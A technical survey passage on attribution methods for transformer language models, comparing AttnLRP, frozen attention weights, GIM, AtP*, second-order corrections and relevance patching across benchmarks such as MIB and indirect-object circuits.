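Only part of the improvement on Llama 2 and Mixtral comes from attention. Both models also have gated MLPs, and Mixtral has a router that uses a softmax to choose among several MLPs. The frozen version treated those gates and routing weights as constants too. When Achtibat and colleagues changed the rules for attention alone, the film-review gap rose from 1.72 to 2.09 and the Wikipedia gap from 7.85 to 9.49, about half of the full improvement each time. Mixtral's accuracy rose from 50% to 70%. On Flan-T5, the new attention rules alone produced all of the much smaller gain.

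Even this ablation doesn't isolate the softmax rule, because it introduced the halving rule in attention at the same time.

On image transformers, propagating attribution through the softmax made little difference. With the gamma rule in the linear layers, the gap was 6.19 for AttnLRP and 6.06 with frozen attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax on such models when speed matters, and note that this also makes the gradients less noisy.

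They also used AttnLRP to find neurons to edit. The small language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the highest-scoring neurons responded to text about cold. Switching it off and strongly amplifying a neuron for sweets made the model write about a candy store. Because the two edits were made together, the result doesn't show how much the first neuron mattered. It also isn't evidence for the attention rules, because both neurons are in MLP layers, which a backward pass with frozen attention weights also reaches.

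### The 2025 comparison

Arras and colleagues compared the two versions of LRP on their subject-verb agreement task, where a good method should give the subject one of the two highest scores. They also included ALTI-Logit, which freezes attention weights and normalisation scales and does not trace attribution back through the MLP layers.

| Model | Weights frozen | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
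| BERT base | 68.8% | 77.5% | not tested |
| BERT large | 56.0% | 64.1% | not tested |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 61.4% |

AttnLRP outperformed the frozen version of LRP on BERT and Llama but did worse on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit did best. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. Llama's gated MLPs probably contribute to its result, since the two versions of LRP also treat the products in those MLPs differently. But gated MLPs can't explain the difference between BERT and GPT-2, because neither model has them.

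The task gives a method a high score for finding the grammatical subject, which the model ought to use to choose the verb. If the model got the verb right by using something else, a faithful method would score badly.

### Agreement with leaving one token out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares attributions with the effect of hiding tokens from BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The researchers hid one token at a time with the attention mask and recorded how much the logit of the predicted class changed. For each text, they computed the correlation between these changes and the attributions, then averaged the correlations over texts.

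On SST, whose texts are single sentences, skipping the softmax by freezing the attention weights raised the correlation from 0.22 with AttnLRP to 0.52. On the much longer IMDB reviews, the correlation barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.26.

You and colleagues then froze the weights in some of BERT's 12 layers and used the AttnLRP rules in the rest:

| Layers with frozen weights | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
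|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that freezing helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since freezing layers 7 to 12 did slightly better than freezing all layers. The IMDB results fit less well, since freezing the last three layers lowered the correlation and freezing the first seven to nine gave the best results.

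You et al. suggest two ways the softmax rule could go wrong. If the attention scores are all equal, the weights are uniform and carry no information about the input, yet LRP spreads attribution over them. If the scores are large but similar, removing one token could change the weights a great deal, and the local slope captures little of that change.

The experiment cannot confirm that the softmax is the cause, because freezing the weights also removes the halving rule from the value product, so the values receive the full attribution of the head's output instead of half. To separate the two causes, one could keep the halving rule and discard the weights' share before it reaches the softmax. If the correlation stayed low, the halving would be the cause.

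Defenders of AttnLRP can also object to the evaluation method, because hiding one token measures the effect of removing it, whereas LRP divides up an output. The two differ when words are redundant. If a long review says in ten ways that a film is bad, hiding any one of them barely changes the logit, although together they determine it. You et al. give correlated words as a possible reason for the small difference on IMDB, and they acknowledge that masking can give the model unnatural input.

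Their own second test supports the objection. It removed tokens cumulatively, from the most and from the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves:

| Ranking | Gap on SST | Gap on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Weights frozen | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Both versions of LRP beat the leave-one-out ranking, by a wide margin on IMDB. AttnLRP was slightly ahead of the frozen version on SST and behind it on IMDB. The small difference on SST shouldn't be given much weight, because the gap varied erratically with the set of frozen layers, from 0.95 with layers 3 to 12 frozen to 0.79 with all 12 frozen.

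AttnLRP also did better on the subject-verb task with BERT, so the ranking depends on the test even for one architecture. The SST result is a good reason to freeze the weights if the goal is to predict the effect of removing one word from a short sentence. It doesn't show that frozen weights divide the output better, or that they predict the effects of removals better in models that generate text.

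### Equivalent networks with different attributions

You and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection, which concerns the halving rule. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, a requirement called implementation invariance. The halving rule violates it for a product of three numbers, such as $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$:

| Order of multiplication | Attribution of 2 | Attribution of 3 | Attribution of 4 |
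|---|---|---|---|
| $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The factor multiplied in last gets half of the total, and the other two share the rest. Setting any factor to zero removes the full 24, so there is no basis in the function itself for favouring one of them.

Attribution also depends on the order of multiplication in an attention layer without a softmax. The products $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are equal, but the values receive half of the attribution in the first and the queries receive half in the second. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits, with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP attributions of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other. Their correlations with the effect of leaving out single pixels were 0.07 and −0.07.

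Integrated gradients gave both networks identical attributions, as it must, but the correlation between those attributions and the effects of leaving out pixels was −0.37. A method can therefore meet this requirement and still be poor at predicting the effects of removals.

Achtibat and colleagues' paper already contains one answer to the objection. Their general rule gives each of $N$ factors an equal share, so treating the three numbers as one product gives 8 to each, whatever the order. The inconsistency appears only when the code splits the product into pairs. You and colleagues propose a similar fix, applying one rule to a larger block of the attention layer, but don't develop it.

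Standard attention also has a softmax between its two products, so swapping their order would change the function. For that reason, You et al. could not run this test on a real transformer and only suggest that the problem may carry over. Still, the example makes it hard to defend the particular shares AttnLRP assigns. The values get one half because their product comes last in the computation.

### Attribution to position

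Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need to encode each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that all existing LRP methods for transformers leave out this positional encoding, and that it should receive its own attribution.

GPT-2 and BERT add a learned position vector $P$ to each token's embedding $E$. The proportional rule for additions splits the attribution of their sum $z$, entry by entry:

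$$R(P) = \frac{P}{E + P} \, R(z).$$

If an entry of the token embedding is 3, the position embedding adds 1, and their sum receives an attribution of 8, then splitting the attribution in proportion to their values gives 6 to the token and 2 to the position. Reporting only the token's share loses the 2 and violates conservation, while reading the attribution at the sum keeps all 8 but doesn't separate the token's share from the position's.

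Llama uses rotary encoding, which has no position vector. In every layer, it rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between tokens. With frozen attention weights, these rotations can't receive any attribution, because they act only on the query-key path. Bakish and colleagues therefore build on AttnLRP. They treat the rotation matrix as a second factor next to the query or key and apply the halving rule. If $\tilde{q}_i$ and $\tilde{k}_i$ are the rotated query and key at position $i$, the position's attribution in one layer is

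$$R(\text{position } i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{k}_i).$$

Standard rules don't lose attribution at this step. A rotation by a fixed angle is a linear map, so the proportional rule passes all the attribution to the query or key. The disagreement is about whether the position should receive some of it.

Bakish and colleagues collect the position's attributions from every layer and add them to the token's own, counting only positive entries. The combined attributions no longer sum to the output. They tested the method by restoring tokens in order of their attribution and measuring how quickly the model recovered its prediction, where a higher score is better. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, the method scored 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.365, and 0.562 on next-word prediction,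 compared with 0.559. For a small Llama model, they report a 51% reduction in a second measure, the error in the logits, but that figure matches the version that uses only the position's attribution. The full method reduced the error by 39%.

How the layers are added up seems to matter as much as the position rule. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positive sums for each layer, the score on Llama 2 7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP. This version also did worse than AttnLRP on two of the three other measures.

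Attribution to position alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP on most of these tests, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that position carries an important part of the signal. For rotary encoding, a simpler explanation is that their formula always gives the position half of what the rotated query and key received, whatever made them important. If a head attends to "terrible" because of its meaning, the position of "terrible" still receives half of the key's attribution. A map of position attributions therefore also shows which words the model attended to, and removing words cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of meaning. Keeping the words and changing their order would test position more directly.

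## When softmax gradients vanish

AttnLRP passes attribution through the softmax as gradient times input, so an attention score with a gradient near zero gets almost no attribution, even if the output depends heavily on it. Attribution patching misses the same scores because it multiplies changes in queries and keys by the same gradient. The gradient vanishes when a head attends so strongly to one position that a small change in the score makes no difference. It also vanishes when a head divides its attention among positions that hold the same information.

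### Saturated attention weights

Suppose a head can attend to two positions with attention scores of 8 and 0, which give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. The content at the first position adds 1 to the target logit per unit of weight, and the content at the second adds nothing. If we replace the first position's key with the corresponding key from another prompt, and this lowers its score to 0, its weight falls to 0.5 and the logit drops by about 0.5.

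Attribution patching predicts almost no change. At a score of 8 the softmax curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.000335, so the predicted drop is 8 × 0.000335 = 0.0027, almost 190 times too small. In the other direction, from 0 to 8, the slope at the start is 0.25, so the estimate is four times too large.

Underestimates do more harm than overestimates when researchers use attribution patching to decide what to test. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend ranking all components by the absolute size of their estimates, then patching them exactly, starting at the top. Exact patching exposes an overestimated component, but an underestimated one may rank so low that nobody tests it. Large models have too many components to test them all. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

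Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates for attention components in Pythia-12B with the results of exact patching. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys. Patching these often changed the attention weights a great deal, as expected if the softmax was saturated.

Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, it combines the query from the second prompt with the keys from the first and computes the resulting attention weights $A'_k$. The estimate is

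$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_k (A'_k - A_k) \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_k}.$$

The same formula gives the correct answer, −0.5, for the changed key in the example. It is exact there because everything after the softmax is linear. In a real model, errors from later layers remain.

Keys take more work because every later position reads the same key, so the estimate must sum the changes over all those positions. A direct calculation for $T$ keys takes a number of steps proportional to $T^3$. But changing one key alters only one score per query, and the softmax rescales all the other weights by a common factor, so a more efficient version needs only about $T^2$ steps, no more than the attention computation in an ordinary forward pass. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

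On the Pythia-12B prompts, the correction moved many of the missed queries and keys up close to their true ranks and accounted for most of the improvement. AtP\* also includes a second fix, GradDrop, for effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by about 5%, the estimate is zero instead of 0.5. GradDrop runs one extra backward pass per layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it drops the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 10, so the component no longer looks irrelevant.

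### Redundant positions

When the softmax saturates, the gradient disagrees with an exact patch, so a better calculation solves the problem. Edin and colleagues (May 2025, revised 2026) describe a case they call attention self-repair, in which the gradient and the exact patch agree but both miss a score's influence.

Write $g_k = \partial f / \partial A_k$ for the rate at which the target changes with the attention weight on position $k$. By the chain rule and the softmax derivative given earlier,

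$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = g_j A_j (1 - A_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k A_k A_j.$$

The weights sum to one, so $1 - A_j$ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \, (g_j - g_k).$$

Each term measures how much the target gains when attention moves from position $k$ to position $j$. The gradient is small when attention saturates, either because $A_j$ is close to 1 and all the other $A_k$ are close to 0, or because $A_j$, the factor in front, is close to 0. A term also vanishes when $g_j$ and $g_k$ are equal, even if attention is not saturated.

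Edin and colleagues illustrate it with a head whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we remove the first score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score has no effect either. If we remove both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0. The gradient of the first score is

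$$0.5 \times \big[\, 0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0) \,\big] = 0,$$

and the gradient of the second is zero for the same reason.

AttnLRP also assigns zero to both scores, which misses that the output depends on the head attending to one of the two equally useful positions and not to the third. Zero seemed reasonable earlier because it doesn't matter which of the two the head attends to. AtP\* doesn't help with the keys, since it reproduces the effect of changing one key at a time, and that effect is zero. It can do better for the query, because a new query changes all the scores together.

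Edin and colleagues compare the situation to a firing squad, an example from Judea Pearl's work on causality. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, stopping only one would not save him, so testing them one at a time makes it seem that neither caused his death.

They also measured how often self-repair occurs. They took the 1% most important attention weights in each input, kept the heads that gave at least two positions a weight above 0.01, and counted a case when the $g_k$ at those positions varied by less than 10% of their mean. Every input contained such cases, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. The counts are hard to interpret because the thresholds are arbitrary and longer inputs give more opportunities for a case.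 The joint-removal test also used only heads that had met the condition for self-repair, so it confirms the mechanism but does not measure how much self-repair distorts a typical attribution.

### Flattening the softmax

Edin and colleagues address this with Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which makes three changes to the backward pass without changing the model's output. Two are familiar from other methods, namely freezing the normalisation scale and applying the halving rule to products. The third is new and computes the softmax gradient at a raised temperature, by dividing all attention scores by a number $T$, recomputing the weights, and using these flatter weights in the gradient formula. Positions that had almost no weight now have some, so the formula compares the redundant positions with others whose content differs.

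A milder version of the example, with scores of 4, 4 and 0, shows the effect. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. The table gives the predicted and actual drops in output when we set one or both of the first two scores to zero.

| | One score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | 0.119 | 0.237 |
| Actual drop | 0.009 | 0.324 |

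The raised temperature brings the joint estimate much closer to the truth but makes the estimate for a single score far worse. The right temperature also varies from case to case. At a temperature of 3, the joint estimate here would be 0.412, which is already too high.

Only the diagnosis has a proof. Suppose $g_k$ is the same at every position whose weight exceeds some small number $\epsilon$. Edin and colleagues prove that for each of those positions

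$$\left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} \right| \le \epsilon \, A_j \sum_{k:\, A_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|,$$

so redundancy must make the gradient small. No theorem says that a raised temperature recovers the joint effect. They developed the technique by trying out what best approximated joint removal, and they chose a temperature of 2 from results for Gemma-2 2B on a fact-checking dataset and a hate-speech dataset. In later tests, every combination of model and dataset had its own best value, and very high temperatures made the attributions worse.

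The GIM paper also admits that its method treats every change as affecting all the redundant scores at once, which may be false for a component that influences only one key. The halving rule assumes that a component contributes equally to both factors of a product, which may also be false.

### Scoring circuits of every size

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on circuits using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *MIB* (2025) because researchers had been evaluating each new method in their own way. The four tasks in its circuit track are the indirect-object task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model runs on every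 task. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement activations.

A method scores the edges of the model's graph, and the benchmark keeps the top-scoring ones as a circuit $C$ and patches all the others. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

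$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it gives the same logit difference as the full model.

Faithfulness depends on how many edges the circuit contains. Mueller and colleagues didn't want one choice of cut-off to decide which method wins, so they measure $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and combine the results in two ways:

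$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges. A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components working against the answer can outperform the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at nearly every size would have a CPR of about 1.5 but a CMD of about 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform a task well and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including unwanted behaviour.

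On the indirect-object task, exact edge patching had the best CMD for GPT-2 small, 0.02, but for Qwen its CMD was 0.49, worse than the 0.15 for edge attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the Qwen result. They also point out that exact patching measures edges one at a time, while the benchmark patches many together. The same gap between separate and joint effects motivates GIM.

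### GIM's scores

Edin and colleagues replaced the ordinary backward pass in edge attribution patching with GIM's, so the method still needs three passes. Its closest competitor is a form of integrated gradients that averages the gradient over five steps between the two prompts. One version interpolates the input embeddings, and a slower version interpolates each layer's activations. The comparison also includes an ensemble from the 2025 competition, which combines integrated gradients with a learned mask over the edges. The means cover 11 combinations of model and task, and dashes mark methods that the researchers could not run on all 11.

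| Method | Mean CPR | Mean CMD | CPR, GPT-2, indirect object | CPR, Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| Exact edge patching | – | – | 2.30 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble | – | – | 2.23 | 1.22 |
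| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 | 2.24 | 2.47 |

GIM had a higher CPR than integrated gradients in all 11 combinations, but it had no advantage on CMD. CPR ranks edges by their signed scores and CMD by their absolute values, and Edin and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. If GIM's strength is telling edges that help the answer from edges that oppose it, that would improve its CPR but not its CMD.

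They consider CMD flawed because a method that correctly finds a strong opposing edge will add it to the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. But the full model contains the opposing edges too, so a small circuit scores worse only if it includes them before the helpful edges they offset. The criticism is therefore fair for very small circuits but weaker for larger ones.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM's separate parts on input tokens instead of circuits because this took less compute. These are the same tests in which removing the frozen scale usually made the scores worse. The table shows the damage from removing the top-scoring tokens, averaged over all 30 combinations of model and dataset. Higher numbers are better.

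| Change to the backward pass | Added alone to the ordinary gradient | Removed from GIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Frozen normalisation scale | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Halved products | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Raised temperature | 0.37 | 0.66 |

The three changes work far better together than any of them does alone. Without the halving rule, GIM does slightly worse than the ordinary gradient. The raised temperature contributes least, since removing it lowered the score in 17 of the 30 combinations and raised it in 9. It also matters least on a second measure, the damage to the prediction when only low-scoring tokens are removed. This damage should be low, and it rose from 0.29 to 0.32 without the raised temperature, to 0.56 without the frozen scale and to 0.60 without the halving rule.

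So the raised temperature, the part of GIM that addresses self-repair, adds little on these tests, and most of GIM's performance comes from the older parts. Without the raised temperature, GIM treats attention and normalisation as AttnLRP does, and AttnLRP beat GIM for several models and datasets. The temperature may matter more for circuits, where the scores of individual edges into queries and keys determine what stays in the circuit. Edin and colleagues expect their results on tokens to carry over to circuits but didn't run the ablation on circuits.

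### A second-order correction

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang computed the quadratic term of attribution patching's error, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, for the whole network rather than repairing one operation. For an activation with thousands of entries, the matrix of second derivatives $H$ has millions, but the calculation doesn't need the full matrix. A first backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ is a single number, and differentiating it in a second backward pass gives $H\delta$. Taking the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ and halving the result gives the quadratic term.

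Its size relative to the ordinary estimate serves as a warning:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

Estimates with $\tilde{R}$ near 1 or above are unreliable. Zhang and Wang propose running attribution patching on every component, flagging those whose $\tilde{R}$ exceeds a threshold, and adding the quadratic term only to their estimates.

The saturated head from the start of this section shows that it is easier to warn about the problem than to fix it. The table shows the change in score from 8 to 0.

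| Method | Predicted drop |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.003 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.013 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.476 |
| AtP\* | 0.500 |
| Actual drop | 0.500 |

Here $\tilde{R}$ is 4, so the method clearly flags the estimate. But the correction barely improves it, because the second derivative is also tiny at a score of 8. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into $K$ steps and recompute both derivatives at each one. They prove that the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

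On 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all the components, but only 36% of those had such an error. Flagging works much better if we ignore the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest true effects, which rarely matter for a circuit.

Zhang and Wang measured the repair by averaging the error over the five heads with the largest true effects in each test and expressing it as a percentage of the range of effects. The factual prompts test recall of a known fact, and a random word replaces one of the early tokens.

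| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |

The correction nearly eliminates the error in two of the three indirect-object tests. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual prompts, the error stays above 40% even with five steps, so most of the problem remains unsolved there.

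A correction can matter for a single head near the cut-off. One head in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4. Its $\tilde{R}$ is 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction moves it to 12th.

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. A $K$-step correction takes $2K$ backward passes. On models with 8 billion parameters or more, the one-step version needed between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Integrated gradients computed separately for every head, which was about as accurate on the smaller models, would have needed around 25 GPU-days. Correcting only flagged components can avoid much of this computation. On GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. On three other models,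 a threshold of 0.3 reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the median error in that sample to adjust the remaining estimates, without using second derivatives. Over many prompts for one task, the method can also learn each component's recurring error.

Zhang and Wang compared their second-order correction with AtP\* and GIM on 20 prompts for Pythia-410M. The error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with their correction. This is weak evidence about AtP\*, because they had to write their own version and describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues. In the larger comparison, GIM was significantly less accurate for single heads than uncorrected attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests,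 which is unsurprising because GIM estimates what happens when several scores change together.

Circuits reverse the order. Zhang and Wang ran the five-step correction on six combinations from the benchmark. Their CPR results for integrated gradients differ from those of Edin and colleagues by less than 0.1, so it is reasonable to set GIM's published scores beside them:

| Model and task | Integrated gradients, inputs | Second-order, five steps | GIM |
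|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2 2B, indirect object | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

More accurate estimates for single edges give better circuits than integrated gradients in five of the six cases, but GIM does as well or better in all six, despite its poor estimates for single heads. The second-order correction leaves out the terms that link two components, and the number of passes needed to compute them all grows with the square of the number of components. On CMD, neither method is consistently ahead.

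## Propagation rules used to find circuits

Most tests of LRP so far were about which input words mattered. Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in August 2025, uses the same rules to estimate the effect of patching an internal component.

### A new coefficient in an old formula

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the target. RelP keeps the change and replaces the gradient:

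$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{RelP}} = (a' - a) \cdot \rho(a)$$

The propagation coefficient $\rho(a)$ is what the backward pass computes at the component when LRP rules replace ordinary derivatives. The method uses the same three passes as attribution patching.

LRP's rules conserve the product $a \cdot \rho(a)$, but RelP multiplies the coefficient $\rho(a)$ by the difference in activation between two prompts, so conservation does not explain why RelP should work.

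Jafari and colleagues list a rule for each kind of operation, but they did not use all of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed the method at the same time and adopted the name RelP, with a different choice for attention:

| Operation | Rule | Jafari and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, RMSNorm | Frozen scale | Used | Used |
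| GELU, SiLU | Identity rule (frozen gate) | Used | Used |
| Linear maps | Ordinary gradient | Used | Used |
| Product in gated MLPs | Halving rule | Used in Qwen2 and Gemma 2 | Used |
| Attention | Frozen weights | Listed, not used | Used |

The two versions treat queries and keys differently. In the experiments of Jafari and colleagues, the ordinary gradient ran through the attention layers, including the softmax, so queries and keys received scores, though these could vanish with the softmax gradient. In the version of Arora and colleagues, nothing passes back through queries and keys. This blocks an important path on the indirect-object task, because the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend.

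### Why a frozen scale can predict a patch

Freezing the normalisation scale poorly predicted the effect of deleting a component, because deletion changes the length of the residual stream vector. Patching usually changes it much less, because the replacement comes from a similar prompt.

Suppose the residual stream at one position is (5, 0) and the patch replaces it with (0, 5). The target is the first entry minus the second, after dividing the vector by its length. The target goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2. Freezing the scale at 5 also gives an estimate of −2. The ordinary gradient gives −1, half the actual change, because its derivative for the first entry is zero, since shrinking that entry also shrinks the scale. The frozen estimate is exact for this normalisation step whenever the old and new vectors have the same length.

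The advantage should be largest when the patch replaces most of the residual stream, and small when it replaces only the output of a single head that writes a small part of the stream. Nanda had already blamed layer normalisation for the failure of attribution patching on the whole stream.

The identity rule helps less. If a patch raises a GELU neuron's input from −2 to 2, the neuron's output rises by 2.00. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 0.34, while the identity rule predicts a rise of 0.09. The identity rule gets the sign right but misses nearly all of the effect, because it holds the gate fixed at its value for an input of −2.

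### Eight models on the indirect-object task

Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in which the second prompt swaps the two names, and used the logit difference as the target. They measured the exact effects of patching the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, then computed the Pearson correlation between these effects and each method's estimates. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first and RelP second, rounded to two decimals.

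| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
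| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

The main result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where RelP raises the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956. RelP also gives a higher correlation for MLP outputs in every other model, though the gain in Gemma 2 is only 0.04. For the residual stream, the gain is between 0.11 and 0.38.

For attention outputs, however, replacing attribution patching with RelP changes the correlation by less than 0.04 in six of the eight models, with a slight fall in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching already worked well in those six, so RelP had little to improve. The correlation changes more in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B.

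RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest of the eight models. Even its best correlation there, 0.62, accounts for less than 40% of the variance in the true effects. On Qwen2-0.5B, which has the same architecture and uses the same rules, every correlation is at least 0.92. Model size may explain the difference, but one large model isn't enough to tell.

For GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP differs from attribution patching only in the frozen scale and the identity rule, so the improvement must come from those two. The GELU example suggests that the scale accounts for most of it, but Jafari and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

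### Circuits for verb agreement

Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find a circuit, since a good correlation for single components doesn't guarantee a good circuit. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". They selected sparse autoencoder features for the circuits on 300 examples and tested the circuits on another 100. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they replaced everything outside it with its average activation. They also measured completeness, the share of the model's performance that survives when only the circuit is removed, which should be near zero.

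RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, and its neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful, although RelP needs only one backward pass. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The evaluation left out the first third of each circuit because early layers process specific words that may not recur in the test sentences.

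Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B with attention weights frozen. They defined neurons as the values just before the MLP layer's last matrix, whereas earlier work had used the entries of the layer's output vector. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP instead of ten-step integrated gradients, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching autoencoder features. RelP did not improve results for features of the residual stream.

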